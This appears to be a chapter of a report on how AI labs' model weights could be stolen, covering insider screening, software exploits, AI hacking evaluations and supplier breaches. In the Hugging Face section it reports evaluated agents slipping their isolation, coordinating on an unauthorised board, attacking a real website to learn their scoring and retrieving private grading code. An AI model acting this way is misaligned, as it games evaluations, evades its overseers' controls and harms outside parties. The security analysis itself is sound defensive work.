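American security agencies use the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the results if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the research supports. The table compares these results with those of the imaginary lab.

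| Test | People flagged | Malicious people caught | Malicious people missed | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab test, 5 malicious among 5,000 | 54 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10 among 10,000 | 1,606 | 8 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms, 10 among 10,000 | 41 | 2 | 8 | 5% |

An agency can therefore investigate 1,598 loyal employees or miss eight of the ten spies. The real results would probably be worse, because all 57 studies the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, while screening relies on vague questions such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets. Spies can also train to beat the test, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed it.

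The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It thought polygraphs might still deter some people or prompt confessions, but advised agencies that use them to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. An AI lab has less choice than these agencies, because a 1988 law bars most private American employers from screening staff with polygraphs.

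Background checks work best on facts an employer can verify, such as identity, qualifications and past employment. Even then they can fail, as they did when KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker. They are much worse at predicting what an honest applicant will do years later. Bunn and Sagan found many cases outside the nuclear industry in which employees showed no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they joined.

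An honest employee can also act under threat, and checking the employee's character would not prevent this. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast after kidnapping the families of two employees and forcing the employees to help.

### Signs that colleagues noticed or missed

Known insiders often showed signs of trouble beforehand, but most of these signs are also common among honest people. Herbig recorded debt more often than any other sign. If 33 percent of malicious insiders and 10 percent of honest employees had debt problems, a search for people with debt problems at the lab with 5,000 staff would find one or two of the five insiders and about 500 honest employees.

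Unexplained wealth may be a more useful sign because it is rarer. Herbig found reports of it for 21 percent of spies, but only after they had begun spying. Reportedly, 3 percent behaved very differently before spying and then returned to normal, and another 4 percent behaved differently both before and during their spying. These figures come mostly from press accounts and court records, which may omit signs that colleagues noticed.

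Disgruntlement seems to be a better sign of sabotage than of theft. Only 51 of the roughly 1,100 people in the Software Engineering Institute's sample showed signs of disgruntlement, and 34 of those sabotaged computer systems. Resignations are far more common than disgruntlement in CERT's cases, which supports Verizon's advice to review the recent activity of people who leave sensitive posts.

Even obvious warning signs don't help if nobody acts on them. For years, the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan told colleagues and superiors that suicide bombing was justified, yet all his official evaluations were positive. In 2009 he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Bunn and Sagan attribute the failure partly to the army's shortage of psychiatrists and partly to a removal process so laborious that no officer wanted to start it. An AI lab could be just as reluctant to investigate a star researcher.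 *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* blames human behaviour for most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents.

### How long insiders go undetected

Of the 67 recent spies in Herbig's study, investigators intercepted 19 before they passed on anything. Of the 48 who succeeded, 34 spied for at least a year and 12 for five years or more. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for 17 years.

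The share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37 percent of those who began before 1980 to 18 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig finds this encouraging, but part of the fall may come from how the study counts. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, when the study's data end, and the most successful recent spies may still be unknown. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, began working for Cuba in 1983, and the public learned of it only in 2013.

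Companies seem to respond much faster. The organisations Ponemon studied took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 a year earlier, although this average includes careless mistakes and excludes undetected incidents. Only 13 percent of incidents were contained within 30 days.

Detection on either timescale is too slow to stop the theft of weights. A spy in a government office may pass on new documents for years, so catching them late still prevents some of the damage. An insider who copies a model's weights needs to succeed only once, and even a slow transfer of two terabytes takes less than three weeks.

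### Whether insider-risk programmes reduce losses

Many companies now run an insider-risk programme, in which security, legal and personnel staff work together to prevent and investigate insider incidents. According to the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), companies with a programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. This is weak evidence that the programmes work, because companies that have one may also be better managed in other ways, and the survey's sponsor profits if more companies adopt them.

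The trend over time is also unclear. Organisations increased the share of their IT budgets spent on managing insider risk from 8.2 percent in 2023 to 19 percent. Yet 68 percent of organisations in the latest survey had more than 20 incidents a year, up from 57 percent in the previous one. The extra spending may have failed to prevent incidents or helped organisations find more of them.

Ponemon also estimates that privileged access management, which restricts and records the use of powerful accounts, saves an average of $6.1 million, compared with $5.1 million for software that looks for unusual behaviour. Given how the institute collected the data, the gap is too small to be strong evidence that access management saves more, but it gives companies no reason to prefer monitoring to access limits.

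### Monitoring costs trust

Heavy monitoring could drive away the people an AI lab most needs, because researchers with offers from several companies can avoid an employer that reads their messages or investigates their debts. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose skilled staff through polygraph screening, both those who wrongly failed and those who feared they might. It also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to the test in the way liars are expected to, which would be a particular problem for a lab with many foreign employees.

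Distrusting employees might turn some of them into malicious insiders. Gardner and colleagues report that insider misbehaviour is less common where employees feel their organisation supports them. This is only a correlation, and good management could explain both the feeling of support and the lower rate of misbehaviour. Gardner and colleagues also point out that privacy law, especially in Europe, restricts how much personal data an employer may collect.

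A lab can limit access without judging anyone's character. If a researcher's account can query a model but not copy its weights, the lab doesn't need to know whether that researcher is loyal, in debt or under threat. The lab can apply the same rule to everyone without accusing anyone. Bunn and Sagan recommend measures against insider theft even where managers believe all their staff are trustworthy. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that, after the alleged bugging at OpenAI, researchers also called for tighter limits on what AI employees can access.

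Access limits slow down research, and staff may resent them if they block ordinary work. A few people must still be able to move the weights and change the permissions. A lab can ask those people to accept close monitoring of what they do with the weights, or require a second person's approval, without searching through the private lives of thousands of others.

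## Exploiting flaws in software

Attackers can bypass access limits by exploiting flaws in the software that enforces them. Just under a third of known breaches already begin with an exploit, and in 2026 AI models became able to carry out whole intrusions for a few hundred dollars or less.

### How a flaw becomes access

A program that accepts outside data may contain a mistake that makes it misbehave when the data is unusual. It might skip a login check, or run part of a message as a command. An exploit is code that triggers such a mistake on purpose. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, found in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that attackers used zero-days in 2025 mostly to run their own commands on a remote machine, and next most often to gain higher permissions on a machine they had already reached.

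At first, the intruder can do only what the faulty program was allowed to do. To get further, they need another flaw or a stolen login. Phone makers isolate programs so strictly that some attackers in 2025 had to chain three or more flaws to reach a single goal.

The easiest flaws to exploit are those the maker has already fixed. The maker releases a patch, which is a corrected version of the software, but many users take weeks to install it. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and somebody often publishes a working exploit that even a hobbyist can use.

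A zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, is harder to get than a known flaw because the attacker has to find it or buy it. Even a company that installs every update on the day of release is vulnerable to it. But each time the attacker uses it, the victim may notice and alert the maker, who can then fix the flaw.

Some states stockpile zero-days, which RAND treats as a separate technique from finding a single one. A zero-day works only against targets that run the affected product. Suppose an AI lab runs 5 percent of the products for which zero-days exist. A randomly chosen zero-day then has a 5 percent chance of being useful against the lab, but the chance that at least one of 50 is useful is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent.

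A stock of zero-days can last for years. In 2017, RAND researchers examined more than 200 and found that they stayed undisclosed for nearly seven years on average. Governments can also add to their stock without finding flaws themselves. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, usually before a patch exists.

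### Why network devices and AI software are exposed

Firewalls, routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home sit at the edge of a company's network. They have to process some data from anyone who connects before they can tell who it is. Most can't run the security software that monitors laptops and servers. Mandiant says companies often run these devices for long periods without updates, and some forget to include them in their patching programmes.

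Charrier and colleagues counted 43 zero-days in business products in 2025, 21 of them in security and networking products. They identified 14 that affected edge devices but think the true number is higher, because attacks on these devices are hard to detect. Many of the flaws were basic, such as failures to check input or permissions.

Edge devices are also useful once an intruder controls them. In 2025, a China-linked espionage group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 exploited two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months. The group took logins from the device's settings files and used them to enter the network as an ordinary user would.

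Machine-learning software is exposed because much of it is young and changes quickly, and its developers often assumed that it would run on a private network of trusted machines. Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work across many computers, lets anyone who can reach its control page run code, because its makers expected users to keep strangers out. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over Ray servers left open to the internet. Charrier and colleagues note that design flaws of this kind are harder for makers to detect, because the software is working as designed.

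An AI lab can't avoid running software that can read the weights, because the programs that load a model onto chips and answer users' questions need that access. A flaw in one of these programs may therefore lead an attacker directly to the weights, whereas an attacker who breaks into a firewall must still reach the systems that hold them.

### The race between patching and attack

The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, so that organisations can fix them first. Verizon's 2026 report found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, according to Tenable, a security company that supplied data for the report. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links this slowdown to workload, since the median organisation had about 50 percent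 more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier.

Organisations fixed fewer than half of the listed flaws, so the 43-day median can't cover all of them and presumably covers only the ones they fixed. If so, they had fixed only about 13 percent of the listed flaws after 43 days.

Attackers have become faster at exploiting software flaws. Mandiant reports that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out, but by 2024 the average was one day before the patch. For 2025, Mandiant estimates an average of seven days before the patch.

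Adding the two figures does not show that attackers have a head start of 50 days, because Verizon's figure is a median and Mandiant's is a mean. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before anyone noticed can greatly lower a mean. Suppose attackers begin exploiting nine flaws ten days after a patch is released, and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch is released. The mean is then seven days before release, even though a company that installs patches within a week is safe from nine of the ten.

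Mandiant's own cases show that companies could still reduce the number of attackers they faced by patching quickly. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business program, before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the July patches, and three more did so afterwards. Nine of the 15 groups therefore attacked when a patch already existed, though some may have done so within hours of its release. These figures count groups, not victims.

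A fast patch doesn't stop groups that exploited the flaw before the patch was released. Google counted 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, including only those that somebody discovered. The yearly count is fairly stable, but the number of break-ins from each zero-day can vary widely. Some lead to a single break-in, while the flaw in Oracle's business software led to more than a hundred.

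Attackers other than states now have zero-days. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google's analysts attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, including 18 to companies that sell spying tools. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten to Chinese-linked espionage groups, double the number for 2024, and nine to groups seeking money. Even a company that has fully patched its software therefore can't assume it is safe from criminals at OC3 on RAND's scale.

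### An insider who sold exploits

Attackers can also get exploits by paying someone to steal them. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, which develops exploits for the United States and its allies and is part of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

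Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison the following February. The Justice Department estimated his employer's losses at $35 million, or roughly $4 million per component. An OC3 group has at most $1 million per operation, so it could not afford to develop tools like these, but it might be able to buy a stolen one.

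If a buyer used one of these exploits to steal an AI model's weights, the theft from the lab would be a technical exploit, because nobody at the lab had done anything wrong. But the buyer would have the exploit because an insider stole it from Trenchant, so the lab could lose its weights even if it had vetted its own staff perfectly.

Information from technical break-ins can help attackers deceive people, too. Mandiant found groups that stole customer records and used the personal details in phone calls to trick their next victims. Stolen code can also lead to new exploits. Charrier and colleagues describe a Chinese-linked campaign in 2025 that used the BRICKSTORM malware to take intellectual property, possibly including source code, from technology companies. Someone who can read a product's source code is much more likely to find flaws in it, and those flaws would affect all of the product's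 users.

### What AI has done to the cost

Until recently, finding a way through a company's network took skilled people weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this alone on simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

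The institute then built harder networks. Zero Energy, the hardest, took five months to design and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier test networks, the designers had planted a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted path. The institute wanted to test whether a model could discover an attack path by itself, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

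OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

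Twelve successes in 12 attempts is strong evidence, despite the small sample. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time.

However, the conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some unintended access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The AI Security Institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so members of the public would not get the same results (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The attack usually takes 15 hours, which would give a real security team time to notice it and cut it off.

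Even so, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for 59 such runs at $168 each, and an OC1 hobbyist's $1,000 would pay for five. RAND defined these levels in 2024, when money mostly bought people's time, and an attacker with a small budget and a very capable model doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

That attacker would first need a model without working safeguards, and open-weight models are the obvious choice because anyone can remove theirs. The Decoder reported that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. It also reported that a full-length run cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the seven-month gap held, an open-weight model able to break into Zero Energy would appear around June 2027. But it may not hold, and the AI Security Institute warned that its comparison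 did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

AI hacking ability has also improved faster than forecast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the older one. Later models have exceeded the faster projection.

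Models still fail to break some targets. The security company Irregular tested how well GPT-6 Astra could find new flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite. The difficulty labels are rough, since GPT-6 Astra did worse on the medium challenges, at 30 percent, than on the hard ones. But a lab that protected its weights as well as the Elite targets would have withstood GPT-6 Astra, at least in these tests.

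OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can attack hardened targets from start to finish with a new strategy, given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

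AI models have already broken into real companies, though most known cases come from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation calculated their scores. OpenAI says its then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra did not take part.

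OpenAI also reported that five agents ran commands on its research computers that month and retrieved private grading code. This matters for weight theft because an AI lab runs many agents inside its own network, so an attack by one of them starts behind the firewalls and login pages that protect the lab from outsiders.

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most of these cases, they used basic methods such as logging in with exposed passwords, rather than sophisticated exploits, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

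Criminals seem to be using AI in a similar way. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. They mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models. So far, AI seems to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper for criminals without giving them a supply of zero-days.

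### AI that finds and fixes flaws

A model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help the software's makers find them. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which lets software makers use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. OpenAI later committed $1 billion over six months to give defenders such as water utilities and small banks access to its security tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

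The volunteers and companies behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. The head of the NCSC gave this figure in early November and said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

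For two weeks, the AI Security Institute's staff used several leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for flaws. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AI labs have even better models for this work and can use them before anyone outside has access.

All of this shortens the life of a zero-day. If a state has stored 100 exploits and AI leads software makers to fix half of the underlying flaws, the state loses half its stock before using it. The seven-year average life that RAND's researchers found dates from a time when few people were looking for flaws and each search was slow.

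But finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them, and fixing them has not sped up as much as finding them. The Center for Internet Security describes flaw-reporting programmes that closed because they received more reports than they could handle, including the one for cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Attackers can also study each new patch to locate the flaw it fixes, and in Verizon's data, organisations left most known exploited flaws at least partly unpatched.

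Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's server. A company that lets an agent change its systems risks interrupting its own business, so it has to test each change and get someone to approve it. An AI lab has the same problem when a patch requires restarting machines during an expensive training run.

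AI may eventually help a well-run lab more than its attackers, because the lab controls its own software and can search all of it for flaws. In the short run, attackers probably have the advantage, because they need only one flaw that the lab has not yet found or fixed.

### What blocks the technical route

After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The median patching time in Verizon's data is weeks. Patching within hours would stop most attackers who wait for a patch, but none who already have a zero-day.

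Taking a device off the internet helps protect both known and unknown flaws from being exploited, because attackers can't exploit a flaw in a machine they can't reach. It may also lead attackers to target people instead, as seems to have happened in the cloud, where far more break-ins begin with deception or insiders than with exploits. A lab that closes off its exposed software should therefore expect more attempts to deceive its staff, such as fraudulent calls to its help desk.

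The best measured results come from writing software in safer programming languages. Older languages such as C let a program read or write parts of memory that it shouldn't touch, and attackers can use such errors to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. After Google's Android programmers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages, the number of memory-safety flaws they found each year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. By 2024 these flaws made up 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76 percent in 2019. Google made other improvements during those years, so the change in languages may not explain the whole decline.

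Memory-safe code can't prevent every software exploit. Charrier and colleagues found that memory-safety flaws accounted for roughly 35 percent of the 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, so nearly 60 would have remained even if every program had been memory-safe. Missing input and permission checks, which are common in edge devices, can occur in any language.

Web browsers are a second, less certain example. Browser makers have spent years adding protections, and browsers' share of exploited zero-days fell to less than 10 percent in 2025. Charrier and colleagues think the protections are working but that attackers have also become better at hiding.

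Isolation forces an attacker to get past more barriers. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one barrier. With three independent barriers between the internet and the weights, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.3^3, or 2.7 percent. But if one stolen administrator login opens all three, the chance rises back to 30 percent or more.

For this reason, Mandiant recommends putting the controls of important servers on a separate network, with separate accounts, that staff can reach only from protected computers, but it doesn't measure how many break-ins this prevents. One of its cases shows how such a design can fail. UNC5221 reached a company's backup system, copied a backup of the software that guarded the company's most powerful accounts, and extracted the logins from it elsewhere. A lab that isolates its weights therefore has to isolate backups and spare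 copies too.

Flaws in the software that isolates programs can also expose a model's weights. Companies often run several AI programs on one machine in containers, which are meant to keep the programs separate. In 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's container software that could let a malicious program escape its container and take control of the machine. A lab can reduce this risk by never running other people's programs on the machines that hold its weights, and by letting those machines send out only the model's answers, at a limited rate. An intruder who found a zero-day in the model-serving software would still need a way to get terabytes of data past that limit.

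## Attacks through suppliers, shared code and misconfigured systems

Even a lab that isolates its weights and vets its staff gives suppliers access to its systems, installs code written by outsiders, and relies on thousands of settings and keys that someone can mishandle. Attacks that exploit these weaknesses are hard to classify as human or technical, because the decisive step may happen at another company or result from an honest mistake.

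| Way in | What the attacker starts with | What the lab trusts | Human-targeted if | Technical if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised supplier | Control of a supplier's account, program or server | The supplier's logins and connections | The attacker deceived or bribed the supplier's staff | The attacker exploited a flaw in the supplier's software |
| Tampered shared code | The ability to change a program the lab installs | The program's maintainers and the site that distributes it | The attacker tricked a maintainer or became one | The attacker exploited a flaw in the system that builds or publishes the program |
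| Exposed data or keys | A link, address or key that outsiders can find | Its own settings and its staff's care | Someone exposed it on purpose | Someone exposed it by mistake |

### Third parties in 48 percent of breaches

Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48 percent of the breaches in its 2026 report. The share was 30 percent a year earlier and 15 percent the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

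SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) lists three kinds of third-party breach. The attacker may exploit a flaw in a vendor's software, break into a vendor that holds the victim's data, or use a vendor's connection to enter the victim's network. This definition is broad enough to include an attack through a firewall that the victim forgot to update, even if the firewall's maker released a patch months earlier.

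So the 48 percent of breaches that involved a third party overlap with the 31 percent that began with an exploit. About 10,600 breaches involved a third party, and about 6,200 began with an exploited flaw. If all those flaws were in vendors' products, the breaches that exploited them would make up 58 percent of third-party breaches. They could also explain more than half of the rise in the third-party share from 30 to 48 percent, since the share that began with an exploit rose by 11 points in the same year.

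Suppliers are often slow to fix basic weaknesses. Verizon found that only 23 percent of third-party organisations whose cloud accounts lacked a properly set up second login step had fully fixed the problem. Fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months. A lab gains little from requiring security keys for its own staff if a supplier's administrator can reach the same data with a guessable password.

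### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems and report flaws.

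The agents exploited weaknesses in third-party sales, personnel and IT software. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to the company's statement in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026).

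Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, so it profits from alarm about such break-ins, while Anthropic has an interest in playing this one down.

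Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting. He also said that outside programs connected to a company's systems are a hard problem for everyone.

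The two accounts of the timing are compatible if the 12 hours cover only the work on the suppliers' software. In that case, the attackers spent days failing to break into software Anthropic had written, then took half a day to get in through software it had bought. The intrusion was a technical exploit, since neither side describes anyone being deceived. Neither has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how hard the break-in was.

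A month earlier, other researchers had used Claude Opus 5 to reach OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours. They also used a technical exploit, combining a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system, according to Jungco (2026) in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*.

### Deceived and disloyal people at suppliers

OpenAI was a customer of Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites. In November 2025 attackers targeted Mixpanel's staff with deceptive text messages, got into part of its systems and exported data. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers from the website where OpenAI's business customers manage their accounts. It did not include passwords, keys or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

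This human-targeted attack deceived someone outside OpenAI, so training OpenAI's staff would not have prevented it. The stolen details could make later fraudulent emails to OpenAI's customers more convincing.

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift, a sales chat program, to copy records that hundreds of companies kept in Salesforce. Salesloft later said that the intruders had access to its GitHub account, where it stored source code, from March to June. It did not say publicly how they got into that account, so the thefts remain unclassified as either a human-targeted attack or a technical exploit.

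Outsiders can also gain access to an unreleased AI model through a supplier. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced limited testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a small group from a private online forum started using it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They also guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the supplier's systems.

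Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the case to a data breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. That breach followed an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI models. If this account is right, the group combined a human route (a contractor's misuse of access) with a technical one (information from a break-in). The group gained use of the model but not a copy of its weights.

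### Tampered code

Developers build modern software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public sites. One package often requires dozens of others. When a lab installs a package, the package's code usually runs with the permissions of the person or system installing it, so a tampered version can read any keys stored on that machine.

A criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with several software projects in the first half of 2026, including LiteLLM, Trivy and Checkmarx. Companies use the last two to check their own code for security problems. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that TeamPCP collected cloud keys and access tokens from build pipelines, the automated systems that turn source code into finished programs, and later sold the access to ransomware gangs. Days afterwards, the group used a tampered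 code editor add-on to take over a GitHub employee's computer and copied roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories.

Tampering with shared code can be a human-targeted or a technical attack, depending on how the attacker gained the ability to change the code. Two examples were human-targeted. In September 2025 an attacker emailed a fake login warning to the maintainer of several very popular JavaScript packages, took over his account and published malicious versions. Another attacker, using the name Jia Tan, spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a compression program found on many servers, before adding a backdoor. The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, an AI package for recognising objects in images, was technical because the attackers tampered with the package by exploiting a flaw in its automated build process.

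TeamPCP's campaign is harder to classify because keys stolen from one project's pipeline can let the thief alter the next project. A long chain of tampered programs could therefore have started with either a deceived maintainer or a software flaw. Tom's Hardware links the LiteLLM breach to allegedly fake security certifications from another company, Delve. Fake certifications might explain why customers trusted LiteLLM, but not how the attackers got in.

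### Keys and files left in public

Developers sometimes paste a key into a program while testing it and then publish the program. In November 2025 the security company Wiz published a survey of companies on Forbes' list of 50 leading private AI firms. Wiz searched GitHub, including deleted copies of projects and employees' own accounts, and found that 65 percent of the companies had exposed at least one working key or similar secret. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings did not reach the company or got no reply.

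Wiz counted any company that had exposed at least one key, and many keys open nothing important, so the survey does not show that 65 percent of AI companies could lose their weights this way. Most firms on the list are also much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Wiz sells products that look for such leaks. But one exposed token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Whoever found it could probably have downloaded some of them without deceiving anyone or exploiting a software flaw.

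Other keys only let people use a model. In early 2025, a key that an xAI employee had left on GitHub worked for about two months and let anyone query dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of Grok.

Companies of all kinds are slow to deal with exposed keys. In Verizon's 2025 data, as reported by Security Management, the median time to fix a secret leaked on GitHub was 94 days. A thief copying two terabytes at a cautious ten megabits per second would need about a fifth of that time.

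Files can be exposed in the same way. In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link meant to share some training data, but it gave access to an entire storage account holding 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found the exposure in 2023. The account held far more data than a leading model's weights, and the link let visitors change files as well as read them.

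Even a company that expects to be attacked can repeat such a mistake. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that part of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in spring 2026 for the second time in just over a year. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release.

A misunderstanding with a supplier can also leave a lab without a barrier it thinks it has. During a security test, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but it had misunderstood its evaluation partner's set-up and the test machines were online. The models then treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A lab that relies on isolation to protect its weights needs to test that the isolation works.

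Statistics have no consistent category for these mistakes. If a thief used an accidentally published key, Verizon could record the theft as credential abuse and also count it under the "human element", even though the decisive step was technical.

### Limiting what suppliers can reach

The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends requiring a second login step for suppliers, removing their inactive accounts and writing security duties into their contracts. A contract gives the lab some leverage over a supplier, but it does not stop an intruder who is already in the supplier's systems.

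Developers need to take special care with outside evaluators, because some safety tests require access to a model's internal workings and even its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops with AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. It recommends giving each evaluator only the access a test requires, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that someone will break in. An expired login is useless to an attacker, whether they got it by deception or through a software flaw. However, evaluators can't test a model properly if the developer gives them too little access.

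The risk of tampered code conflicts with the advice to install patches within hours. The malicious JavaScript packages of September 2025 were online for about two hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. But it would also have stayed exposed for an extra day to any flaw that an update fixed. A lab can reduce the conflict by installing urgent security fixes at once and delaying routine updates, although an attacker could disguise a tampered version as an urgent fix.

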